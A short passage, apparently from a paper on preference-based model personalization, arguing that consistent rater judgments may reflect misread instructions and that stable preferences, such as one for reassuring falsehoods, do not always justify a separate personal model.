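Repeated judgments can't show that a rater consistently misreads a question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe some raters who take "helpful" to mean "informative" and others who take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each rater could answer the same way every time, and a model trained for each rater could predict their later judgments, even if everyone wanted the same thing from an assistant. To check whether the groups want different things, a developer could spell out the criterion and ask again, or interview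 some of the raters. If the groups then agree, the instructions need fixing, and separate models would only reproduce the misunderstanding.

Even a stable preference that the rater has understood correctly may not justify a personal model. Shirali and colleagues note that a single model may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a user who always prefers reassuring falsehoods would pass every test in this section.
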